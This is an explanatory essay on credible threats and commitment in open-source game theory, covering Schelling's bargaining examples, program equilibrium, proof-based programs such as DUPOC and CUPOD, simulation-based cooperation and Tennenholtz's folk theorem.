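# Threats and commitment between agents that can read each other's source code

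## What makes a threat credible, and what changes when code can be read?

In game theory, a threat is an announcement that one party, the threatener, will harm another, the target, unless the target meets a demand. Extortion relies on such threats, as do many strikes, price wars and policies of nuclear deterrence. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, and there is often nothing left to gain by it once the target has refused, so the target has good reason not to believe the threat. Economists have studied this problem of credibility since the 1950s. A smaller and newer literature looks at players who can read each other's decision procedures before they act, as one program can read another's source code. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell call this area open-source game theory. Open code lets a threatener prove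 that it will punish a refusal, but it also lets a target prove that it will refuse.

### Why Bob need not believe Alice

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of a threat. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value money in proportion to its amount. Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob and says she will press the button if he doesn't pay.

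There are at most three moves. Alice threatens or keeps quiet, Bob pays or refuses, and after a refusal Alice either executes the threat (presses the button) or backs down. Measured as changes from where the two of them started, the payoffs are:

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice executes | −500 | −10,000 |
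| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice backs down | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out reputation because Alice and Bob meet only once and nobody is watching. Otherwise, Alice might press the button to make her next threat more believable, and Bob might refuse to avoid attracting other extortionists.

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction. They work out what the player with the last move would do, then step back one move at a time, taking the later choices as known. Alice moves last. If Bob has refused, she can press the button and lose $500 or leave it alone and lose nothing, so she leaves it alone. Bob can work this out too, so he knows that he can either pay $1,000 or refuse at no cost, and he refuses. Alice can therefore see at the start that a threat would gain her nothing, and she won't make one if it takes any effort.

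Making the harm bigger does not make Alice's threat credible. Even if the button destroyed a million dollars of Bob's money, she would not press it after a refusal, because pressing it would still cost her $500. If pressing it earned her $500 instead, she would press it after a refusal, and Bob would know that. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, prefers to call this a "warning". In his usage, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want to call them anyway, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat, because you would clearly prefer not to.

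However, Nash equilibrium, the most widely used solution concept in the field, does not rule out Alice's success. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for caring about it: if everyone believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would want to do something else, and the prediction would fail. Suppose that Alice's strategy is "threaten, and execute if he refuses" and Bob's is "pay". Bob cannot gain by switching, since refusing would cost him $10,000 instead of $1,000. Alice cannot gain either, since $1,000 is the most she can get. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though it rests on a punishment that Alice would not want to inflict, and never has to, because Bob pays.

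Nash equilibrium requires good choices only along the path that the players actually follow, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains. In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection. The strategies must form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, meaning every part that begins at a later decision and could stand as a game of its own. One subgame begins after Bob refuses. Alice's only choice there is between −500 and 0, and her plan picks the worse one, −500. Backward induction finds the equilibria that pass Selten's test, and in those Bob keeps his money.

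### Schelling's answer: bind yourself, and be seen to do it

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how a threat can work even on a target who reasons perfectly well. The threatener makes a commitment, which is a binding choice of future behaviour made before the occasion for it arises. Schelling published the core of this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which he later reprinted as the second chapter of his book.

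His example there is a man who wants to buy a house. It is worth $20,000 to him, the seller knows this, and he would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher is useless, since the seller knows that he would. So he makes an enforceable and irrevocable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The house would now cost him $22,000 at a price of $17,000, so he would walk away, and his claim that he will not pay more than $16,000 has become true. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

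Alice can use the same device. Say she bets $600 that she will press the button if Bob refuses. Backing down now costs her $600 and pressing costs her $500, so at the last move she presses. Nothing is wrong with backward induction; it simply starts from different numbers. Bob, looking ahead, compares losing $1,000 with losing $10,000 and pays. Alice collects her money, keeps her $500 and wins or loses nothing on the bet, which never comes into play. (She could have asked for a good deal more. Once she has bound herself, Bob prefers paying any sum short of $10,000.)

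Alice's threat can work even if Bob is unsure she will carry it out. If he puts the probability at *p*, refusing costs him 10,000*p* on average, so he does better to pay the 1,000 when *p* exceeds one in ten. Alice also takes a risk, because a binding commitment holds even if she has misjudged Bob. If he pays with probability *q*, committing earns her 1,000*q* − 500(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only when *q* is above one third.

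Bob has to know about the bet. For Schelling, a commitment that the other side cannot see or understand gives up flexibility needlessly. He therefore pays close attention to messengers, publicity and broken lines of communication, since a kidnapper who cannot reach the family, for example, cannot expect a ransom. Readable code would do well at making a commitment visible and understandable to the other side.

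So far we have assumed that Alice binds herself first. Suppose instead that Bob first makes it impossible for himself to pay, and that Alice can see this. Schelling mentions trucks with a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, and bank vaults with time locks. Alice can then keep quiet and get 0, threaten and back down and get 0, or bind herself to carry out the threat and lose $500. She may still be able to commit, but she no longer has a reason to. Bob loses nothing by refusing, and the outcome is (0, 0).

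So the same table gives (1000, −1000) or (0, 0) depending on who commits first. Schelling treats the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move. A threat is a slightly unusual case because the threatener commits early to a *reaction*, a rule for what to do after the target has chosen. This leaves the target with the last clear chance to avoid the damage, as the threatener intends. Bob has to protect himself before Alice commits, because if he refuses afterward, she will press the button.

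Two agents may also commit without seeing each other's commitment in time. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, with each letter binding once signed. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then they are stuck with incompatible promises. For Alice and Bob, the result is (−500, −10,000), the worst outcome in the table for each of them.

Selten's test came after Schelling's book and was partly influenced by it. According to Myerson, Selten said in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises, questions that game theory at the time assumed away. But Schelling's examples depend on circumstances, such as a court that enforces bets, a legislature that has gone home, or a reputation that someone can pledge. Whether a person can find such a device when they need one is partly luck.

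### Programs in place of players

A computer program is a more general kind of commitment device, as long as other people can read it. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) builds a formal model on this observation. It starts from a point John von Neumann made in the 1940s about the design of computers, that a program is both a set of instructions for a machine and a file that another program can open and compare with other files.

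In a program game, each designer submits a program that reads the source code of the other designer's program and then chooses an action. The programs play the ordinary game, and the designers play a larger game in which each move is to choose a program. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs that forms a Nash equilibrium of the larger game, meaning that neither designer can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz requires every program to stop and name an action whatever the other program's code contains, and he guarantees this by using a small language without loops. The action may be randomised, such as "cooperate with probability 0.7".

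His main illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use (cooperate) or to keep it closed (defect). Each does best by keeping her own closed while the other opens his, both prefer opening to a mutual refusal, and the worst position is to be the only one who opens. Tennenholtz writes the payoffs as letters in the right order; a convenient set of numbers, with the row player's payoff first, is:

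| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

When two people who cannot read each other play the game once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives each of them 0. Defecting gives a player 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 0 rather than −1 against a defector.

The simplest programs ignore their opponent's code. Critch and colleagues call the program that always cooperates CooperateBot and the one that always defects DefectBot. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, because no program can get more than 0 against an opponent that always defects. Readable code therefore does not prevent mutual defection by itself. It does allow programs to base their actions on their opponent's code, and some of these programs use it to decide when to punish.

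How hard can anyone punish? The measure is the security level, the payoff a player can be held down to when the other side does its worst. Tennenholtz's name for it is the "threat point", though nobody need have announced anything. For player *i* facing player *j* it is the minimax value

*v*ᵢ = min over *s*ⱼ of max over *s*ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ),

where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, and the strategies *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ may be randomised. In words, *j* picks the strategy that hurts *i* most, given that *i* will make the best of it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the most hurtful thing to do is to defect, the best reply is to defect back, and the security level is 0 for both players. Alice's is also 0, since Bob can refuse and she can leave the button alone. Bob's depends on what the rules let Alice do. If she can press the button only after a refusal, she cannot push him below −1,000, because he can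 always pay. If she can press it whatever he does, his security level is −10,000.

In a program game, unlike in Schelling's account, neither designer moves first, because they submit their programs without seeing each other's. Yet each program can respond to the other as though it had moved second, so it is unclear who commits first. Alice's designer can write a program that carries out its threat after any refusal, Bob's designer can write one that never pays, and either can write one that first checks which kind of opponent it faces.

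Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, say that such a model might describe interactions involving AI agents, institutions that are transparent to each other, and commitments more generally. A company that reads another company's bylaws is in a similar position.

### What "the code can be read" takes for granted

The phrase contains three assumptions, and the argument for credibility needs all of them.

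Reading Alice's code makes her threat credible only if the code she shows is the code she runs. Critch and colleagues build this assumption into their definitions by giving every agent a valid copy of its own source. Otherwise, Alice could show a program that carries out her threat and run one that backs down. If Bob suspected this, he would consider which program she would prefer to run, conclude by backward induction that she would back down, and refuse her demand, as he would if he couldn't read her code.

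*The code is complete.* Nothing outside the visible text may affect what the agent does. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä notes that work on program equilibrium starts from complete information about the other agent's code, and she doubts that inspection could easily provide it. An agent might have secretly changed something in its surroundings before letting others read its code. Alice's program would fail this condition if it could be stopped by an off switch that the visible code does not mention.

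*Nobody can change the code afterwards.* Schelling noticed an equivalent weakness in the house buyer's bet, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it. If Alice can edit her program after Bob has refused, she will, because the edit saves her $500. Bob has a much stronger incentive to edit his. If Alice really has bound herself to carry out her threat, he saves $9,000 by deleting the line that forbids him to pay.

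All three are idealisations, and how far anyone could check them in practice is a separate question. Even if they held perfectly for both sides, it would be unclear who benefits.

One argument is that readable code helps the threatener. Alice didn't get her $1,000 because Bob didn't believe her threat, and reading her code would have convinced him. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but has less reason to do so if the other driver cannot see it. The agenda also points out that transparency can work against the threatener, because a country that monitors another closely is likely to notice it building a doomsday device while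 there is still time to react.

The other line of thought favours the target. If Alice can read Bob's program and sees that it never gives in to threats, she knows in advance that threatening him will gain her nothing, so she leaves him alone. Baumann considers the extreme case, in which both agents have visible source code and can simulate each other perfectly. He writes that this answer comes to mind first, but that it is just as plausible on its face that the threatener verifiably commits to carrying out the threat and the target, predicting this, gives in. He finds no obvious solution and leaves open whether better prediction on both sides helps the threatener or the target.

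## How can an agent whose code is visible commit to punishing defection?

An agent can commit to punishing defection by writing the punishment into its code. When the condition for punishment is met, the code carries it out without checking whether punishing is still worthwhile. Schelling's house buyer needed a bet to keep himself from giving in later, but a program needs no such device if the visible code is complete and cannot be changed later.

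The Effective Altruism Foundation lists two ways to make a threat like Alice's credible: attach a penalty to not carrying it out, as her bet did, or remove the option of not carrying it out. Alice can remove that option by choosing a program that presses the button after any refusal. Her last decision is then the choice of program, which she makes before Bob refuses, so under backward induction there is no longer a point at which she would back down.

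People sometimes behave as if they had such a line of code in them. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Rejecting a small offer costs money and gains nothing, much like carrying out a threat, yet people typically reject unfair offers, as the Effective Altruism Foundation points out.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, punishing is less of a sacrifice than it is for Alice. A player would want to defect against a defector anyway, so "I will defect if you do" is what Schelling calls a warning rather than a threat. The promise that goes with it, "I will cooperate if you do", is harder to believe, because defecting against a cooperator gives a player a better outcome. If the other player doesn't believe the promise, the warning won't deter her, since she expects defection whatever she does. Readable code can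 make both the warning and the promise believable.

A program that cooperates only with cooperators has to find out what its opponent will do, but the opponent may be trying to find out the same thing about it. Designers have found three ways around this circularity. The program can compare its opponent's source code with its own, look for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, or run the opponent's code.

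### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program compares its opponent's source code with its own, character by character. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz later used the same program. Its designer can either give it a copy of its own text or write it as a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code.

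Suppose that both designers submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each designer gets 2. If one designer submits a program with any other text, her opponent's program will defect, because it checks only whether the texts match. She then gets 0 if her own program defects and −1 if it cooperates, both of which are worse than 2. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium.

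The method's reliance on an exact match is also its weakness. If one designer adds a comma to a comment, which doesn't affect how her program runs, each program finds that the other's text differs from its own. Both defect, and each designer gets 0. Cooper and colleagues imagine two communities that each write a slightly different version of the program. Members cooperate within their own community and defect against everyone in the other. Designers who use this method therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand or copy it from the same place.

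A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself doesn't have to analyze its opponent's behavior, and comparing the source code takes almost no time. But it punishes every cooperator that isn't a copy. Against CooperateBot it gets 3 and the other side gets −1, so it benefits from the mistake. Against a differently written version of itself, the mistake leaves each side 2 worse off. Exact matching is enough for Tennenholtz's general theorem about which payoffs program equilibria can reach, but a designer who can't be sure of the exact text of the other side's program should not rely on it.

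### Cooperating on proof

Two programs with different source code can behave the same way, and a program can sometimes prove how another will behave. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search covers every string of up to *k* characters, where *k* is the proof budget, which the designer fixes in advance.

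The proofs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can represent any computable function, so the system can be used to prove facts about programs in any language. Mihály Bárász and colleagues published the idea in 2014 under the name FairBot. According to Oesterheld, FairBot originated in unpublished work by Slepnev. The 2014 version does not limit the length of the proof, so it is not strictly a program, because no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Andrew Critch fixed this in 2019 by limiting the length, and showed that the limited version still works.

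Nobody can exploit DUPOC, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so the opponent does cooperate. This holds for every opponent and every budget, so DUPOC's designer can never end up with a payoff of −1.

The outcome is much harder to see when DUPOC meets a copy of itself. Each program cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, so a proof would apparently have to show that the copy proves that the first program proves that the copy proves, and so on, which no finite text could do. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that both programs would finish searching without finding a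 proof, and so defect.

In fact both cooperate. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take some statement *P*, and suppose that a formal system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true". Löb showed that the system can then prove *P* itself. In symbols, write ⊢ *P* for "the system proves *P*", and □*P* for the statement, made inside the system, that *P* has a proof. Then:

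if ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then ⊢ *P*.

A sound system can prove □*P* → *P* only for the statements *P* that it can already prove. This may seem surprising, because one would expect a sound system to prove it for every statement.

Let *P* be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with its copy". If there is a proof of *P*, DUPOC's search will find it and DUPOC will cooperate, so □*P* → *P* holds. The proof system can verify this implication from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *P*. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

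The theorem's own proof shows where the endless regress goes. Ignoring the budget for a moment, it runs as follows.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then *P*". In symbols, ⊢ Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → *P*). Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Putting this together with what Ψ asserts yields a proof of *P*. Hence ⊢ □Ψ → □*P*.
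3. DUPOC's code gives ⊢ □*P* → *P*, and so ⊢ □Ψ → *P*.
4. But □Ψ → *P* is just what Ψ asserts. The system has therefore proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ now has a proof, ⊢ □Ψ, and step 3 gives ⊢ *P*.

One sentence that refers to itself does the work that seemed to need infinitely many layers.

A real program can only search for proofs up to some length limit, so the argument has to account for proof length. Here □ₖ means "has a proof of at most *k* characters", and *P*[*k*] is the statement that DUPOC with length limit *k* cooperates with its copy. Critch proved in 2019 that if the proof system can show that □ₖ*P*[*k*] → *P*[*k*] for all large *k*, then it can also prove *P*[*k*] for all *k* above some threshold. A single proof of fixed length covers all these values. Applying it to a particular *k* adds little more than the digits of *k*, so the whole proof fits within the limit when *k* is large enough.

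Two DUPOCs are also in equilibrium, because neither designer can gain by switching to another program. If DUPOC cooperates with the new program, that program must be cooperating too, and its designer gets 2 as before. If DUPOC defects, she gets at most 0.

The argument still works when the agents act with some randomness. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. Two copies of it both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, so when *q* is 95%, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

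### What a proof requires, and whom it misses

Unlike exact matching, DUPOC needs an opponent whose code it can reason about. Cooper and colleagues warn that if the opponent is, say, a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible. The search for a proof is also slow if DUPOC tries every string in alphabetical order, because the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the designer can choose the search order. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. When Critch and colleagues wrote, it was still an open problem whether a more flexible DUPOC could run on an ordinary computer, and they guessed that it could.

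DUPOC errs by defecting against opponents that would cooperate but whose code is too tangled for a short proof to show it. In that one game, DUPOC's designer gets 3 instead of 2, and the cooperator gets −1. An opponent's designer who foresees this will either write clearer code or defect as well, and if both defect, each gets 0. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage of DUPOC, because it rewards cooperation that others can easily check. DUPOC also cooperates with any opponent that reliably rewards such cooperation, however different its code is from DUPOC's own.

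Its mirror image is CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", which searches for a proof that its opponent will defect and defects only if it finds one. Because its proof system is sound, it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. If it can search only proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

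Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks like the more cooperative program. Let *P* be "CUPOD defects against its copy". If *P* has a short enough proof, CUPOD finds it and defects, so □*P* → *P* holds and *P* again follows by Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues warn that if institutions have been getting along mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal, opening their books to each other can make a prediction of betrayal self-fulfilling. They advise such institutions to adopt the rule "we cooperate once we know they will" before they open their books. Two institutions with that rule could sign a nonbinding joint statement that both will cooperate, and reading it would trigger the policies that make it true.

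Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they could not prove it. An argument from symmetry may fail because the proof checker inside each program need not treat "cooperate" and "defect" alike, even though the programs look like mirror images with the two words exchanged.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) repaired the argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by choosing a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Their system adds two symbols to arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. Exchanging the actions turns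 one of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.

The symmetry of the proof system means that the two agents' proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because no agent can exploit DUPOC. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and gets a payoff of 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1. The result holds at every search budget, and Duclaux and colleagues checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. They establish it only for their own proof system, and one without the exact symmetry might give another outcome.

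An agent that punishes only when it can prove its opponent will defect can be exploited. CUPOD can read all of DUPOC's code but never finds a proof that DUPOC will defect, so it cooperates while DUPOC defects. DUPOC defects because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and it can be hard to prove that such a search will fail.

Duclaux and colleagues show why with a small program that searches for a proof that it will defect. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false, so it defects. If a proof that a search fails could always fit within that search's budget, there would be a proof within the budget that this program defects, and the search would have found it. A proof that a search fails must therefore sometimes be longer than the search's budget. How much longer is an open question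 in logic. The question also affects some cooperators. Nobody yet knows whether DUPOC can find the proof it needs when an opponent cooperates only because the opponent's own search has failed.

Small changes in wording can make a punishing program far harsher than its designer meant. DIMCID, another program from Critch and colleagues, defects if it can prove that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They meant it to defect only against would-be exploiters, and left it as an easy exercise to show that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough proof-search budget, it defects against everyone. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove its condition for defecting, and it would defect. By Löb's theorem, this is enough to guarantee that it does.

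### Running the opponent's code

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running, or simulating, the opponent's code. If two programs only simulated each other, neither would ever stop. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

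When two copies meet, the first simulates the second with probability 1 − *e*, the simulated second simulates the first with probability 1 − *e*, and so on. The chance that this chain reaches *n* simulations is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. On average it contains (1 − *e*)/*e* simulations, or nine if *e* is one in ten. It ends when a program cooperates without running a simulation. Each program earlier in the chain then copies the move of the program it simulated, so the first copy cooperates too.

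A defector can exploit the outright cooperation. DefectBot's opponent cooperates with probability *e* and defects otherwise, so DefectBot earns 3*e* on average. Its designer could have earned 2 by cooperating, so defection is the worse choice as long as *e* is below two thirds.

Defecting only some of the time does not help her either. In these payoffs, an opponent's cooperation is always worth 3 to a player and her own cooperation always costs her 1. If her program cooperates with probability *p*, the simulating program cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, and she earns

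3(*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*) − *p* = 3*e* + (2 − 3*e*)*p*.

If *e* is below two thirds, this rises steadily with *p* and reaches 2 when she always cooperates. Oesterheld's payoffs are one point higher in every cell and give the same limit.

Simulation requires less than proof does, because the program only has to run its opponent's code, not understand it. In principle, the opponent can therefore be a neural network. The program also treats opponents that behave alike the same way, even if their code differs. However, it is less protected than DUPOC. Against DefectBot, it loses *e* on average because of the mechanism that makes sure it halts. A designer can make *e* smaller, but the chains of simulations then grow longer.

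When a program simulates its opponent to decide whether to punish, its mistakes come from chance. If the opponent cooperates nine times in ten, the simulation may show a defection when the opponent cooperates in the real game, and the program then punishes a defection that didn't happen. Over many such games, the program punishes about as often as the opponent defects, but often in games where the opponent cooperated.

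### More than two players

Simulation runs into trouble when a third player joins. Suppose that each program cooperates outright with probability *e* and otherwise simulates both of the others. Every run then starts 2(1 − *e*) further runs on average. If *e* is below one half, that is more than one, and the simulations multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues work out how likely such a process is to end at all. Call this probability *f*. A run ends if it cooperates outright, or if it starts two simulations and both of them end, so

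*f* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*f*².

The two solutions for the probability that the programs ever finish are 1 and *e*/(1 − *e*), and the smaller one is correct when *e* is below one half. If *e* is 0.1, the programs have a one in nine chance of ever finishing.

A program could simulate just one of its opponents, chosen at random, and copy that opponent's move. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 and each defector keeps 2. They calculate that cooperation is an equilibrium as long as *e*, the probability that a program cooperates without simulating anyone, is at most one third. This works because defecting hurts both opponents equally, so a program can punish a defector without knowing which of them defected first.

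In other games, the punisher has to know whom to blame. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which players 2 and 3 can each give 3 points to everyone or take 8, while player 1 can only move 3 points from one of them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have started it, or may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a simulation further down. Player 1 can't tell which, and punishing the wrong player would give 3 points to the culprit.

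One solution is to coordinate when the programs stop simulating each other. Each program receives the same sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below *e*. This count is its "time step". At time step 0, a program plays an opening move without simulating anyone. At a later step, it simulates all the programs, itself included, at every earlier step. It cuts numbers off the front of the sequence before passing it on, so each simulated program gets a lower count and therefore runs at an earlier step. No chain of simulations can be longer than the first program's count, so the process halts. The simulations also give the program a whole history of play, which shows who defected first.

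The number of simulations still grows very quickly, because each program at each step needs all the earlier simulations again. Most of these are duplicates, so a program can avoid repeating them by storing its results and looking them up. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is finite with stored results, but infinite without them when at least two of the programs use an *e* below one half.

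Besides making the programs stop, the shared random numbers help them coordinate punishment. In another example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone runs off with 14 and leaves the others nothing. The other two can prevent this if they both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9, but a pirate who hires a lawyer alone can't stop the defector.

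If each program has its own private random numbers, a pirate's program can defect three times in four and base this choice on a random number that stays fixed throughout any one opponent's simulations. Each opponent then sees either only defection or none. Each has at most a three in four chance of seeing defection, independently of the other, so quite often only one of them responds. Whichever punishment they choose, the defector averages more than 10.6 gold pieces, which is more than it would get by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about halting, programs that work purely by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation among these pirates unless the programs share a source of randomness.

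### Do different cooperative programs cooperate with each other?

Two designers who both want cooperation may choose different ways to secure it. The table gives the average payoffs in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, listing the payoff of the program on the left first. The payoffs are for large proof budgets and, in the case of CUPOD against DUPOC, for the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues.

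| | Against a copy | Against DUPOC | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact match** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **DUPOC** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **CUPOD** | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulation** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | −*e*, 3*e* |

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can't cooperate with a program that uses any other method, because the two texts differ. It is more surprising that DUPOC and the simulating program cooperate, since DUPOC reasons about its opponent's code while the simulating program just runs it. Oesterheld shows that Löb's theorem covers this pairing too. Let *P* be "the simulating program cooperates with DUPOC". If *P* has a proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. If DUPOC cooperates, the simulating program does too, either outright or by copying DUPOC's move. Together these give □*P* → *P*, so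 *P* follows by Löb's theorem and both programs cooperate.

He extends the result to two more programs. CIMCIC, from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. PrudentBot, from Bárász and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. The second condition lets PrudentBot exploit CooperateBot, which DUPOC does not do. Critch and colleagues suggest that this could benefit a whole population, because defectors would find it harder to survive without unconditional cooperators to exploit.

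Oesterheld finds that any two of these four programs (DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the simulating program) cooperate and form an equilibrium, with one condition. The simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability *e*, so PrudentBot must not require its opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability greater than 1 − *e*. If it does, PrudentBot defects against the simulating program, which then defects with probability 1 − *e*.

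His proofs put no limit on the length of PrudentBot's search, and a limit matters more for PrudentBot than for DUPOC. To show that a program like DUPOC would defect against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that a search fails. The original PrudentBot does this by using stronger axioms for its second test, those of arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is free of contradictions. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with a limited search, but stronger axioms alone don't solve the problem there, because the proof must also be short enough. This version cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC and its own copies if the proofs fit within the limit, and defects against all three if they don't. Whether they fit depends on the same open question about failed searches.

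Duclaux and colleagues also let a mixed population of eight programs evolve, among them CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The programs met at random, and each one's share grew whenever it earned more than the average. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation. DUPOC sometimes took over completely, but more often it lived alongside CooperateBot and a third program that cooperated with both. DefectBot could have spread in a population of only CooperateBots, but none of the eight programs could earn more against a population of DUPOCs than DUPOC itself did.

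The outcomes of two pairings in this experiment depend on the unsolved question about failed searches. When Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with the opposite assumption about that question, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation. But mutual defection was still an equilibrium of the game between designers, and a designer who expects to face DefectBot gains nothing by submitting DUPOC.

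## Which agreements can such agents sustain, and is extortion among them?

Programs that read each other can sustain any agreement that gives both designers at least their security levels. Tennenholtz proved this in 2004, and his proof covers both mutual cooperation and payments made under threat.

### The folk theorem

A pair of payoffs is feasible if some pair of strategies produces it, with each player allowed to randomise independently of the other. By the theorem, a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives each player *i* at least the security level *v*ᵢ. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games that was widely known in the field before anyone published it. Players in a repeated game punish a defector in later rounds, but programs don't need later rounds because they can detect a deviation in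 the other side's code before anyone acts.

To build such an equilibrium, the designers choose the strategies that produce the payoffs they want. They then write one program text containing two strategies for each player, one that carries out the player's part of the agreement and one that holds the other player to their security level.

1. Check which player it is playing for.
2. Compare the other player's program with its own text.
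3. If the texts match, play the agreed part for its own side.
4. If they differ, play the strategy that holds the other player to their security level.

Both designers submit this text. If one submits anything else, the other's program holds her to *v*ᵢ, which is no more than the agreement gives her. Because the text contains both players' parts, the two programs can be identical even when the agreement assigns different actions to each player.

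Conversely, no program equilibrium gives a player less than the security level *v*ᵢ. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player in a two-player game has a strategy, possibly randomised, that guarantees *v*ᵢ whatever the other does. A designer who was getting less could switch to a program that ignores its opponent's code and plays that strategy.

The condition does not depend on how much punishing would hurt the punisher, because neither program punishes as long as both designers submit the agreed text.

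### A lopsided deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Suppose the agreement is that the row player always cooperates and the column player defects with probability 0.6. On average, the row player gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2, and the column player gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6.

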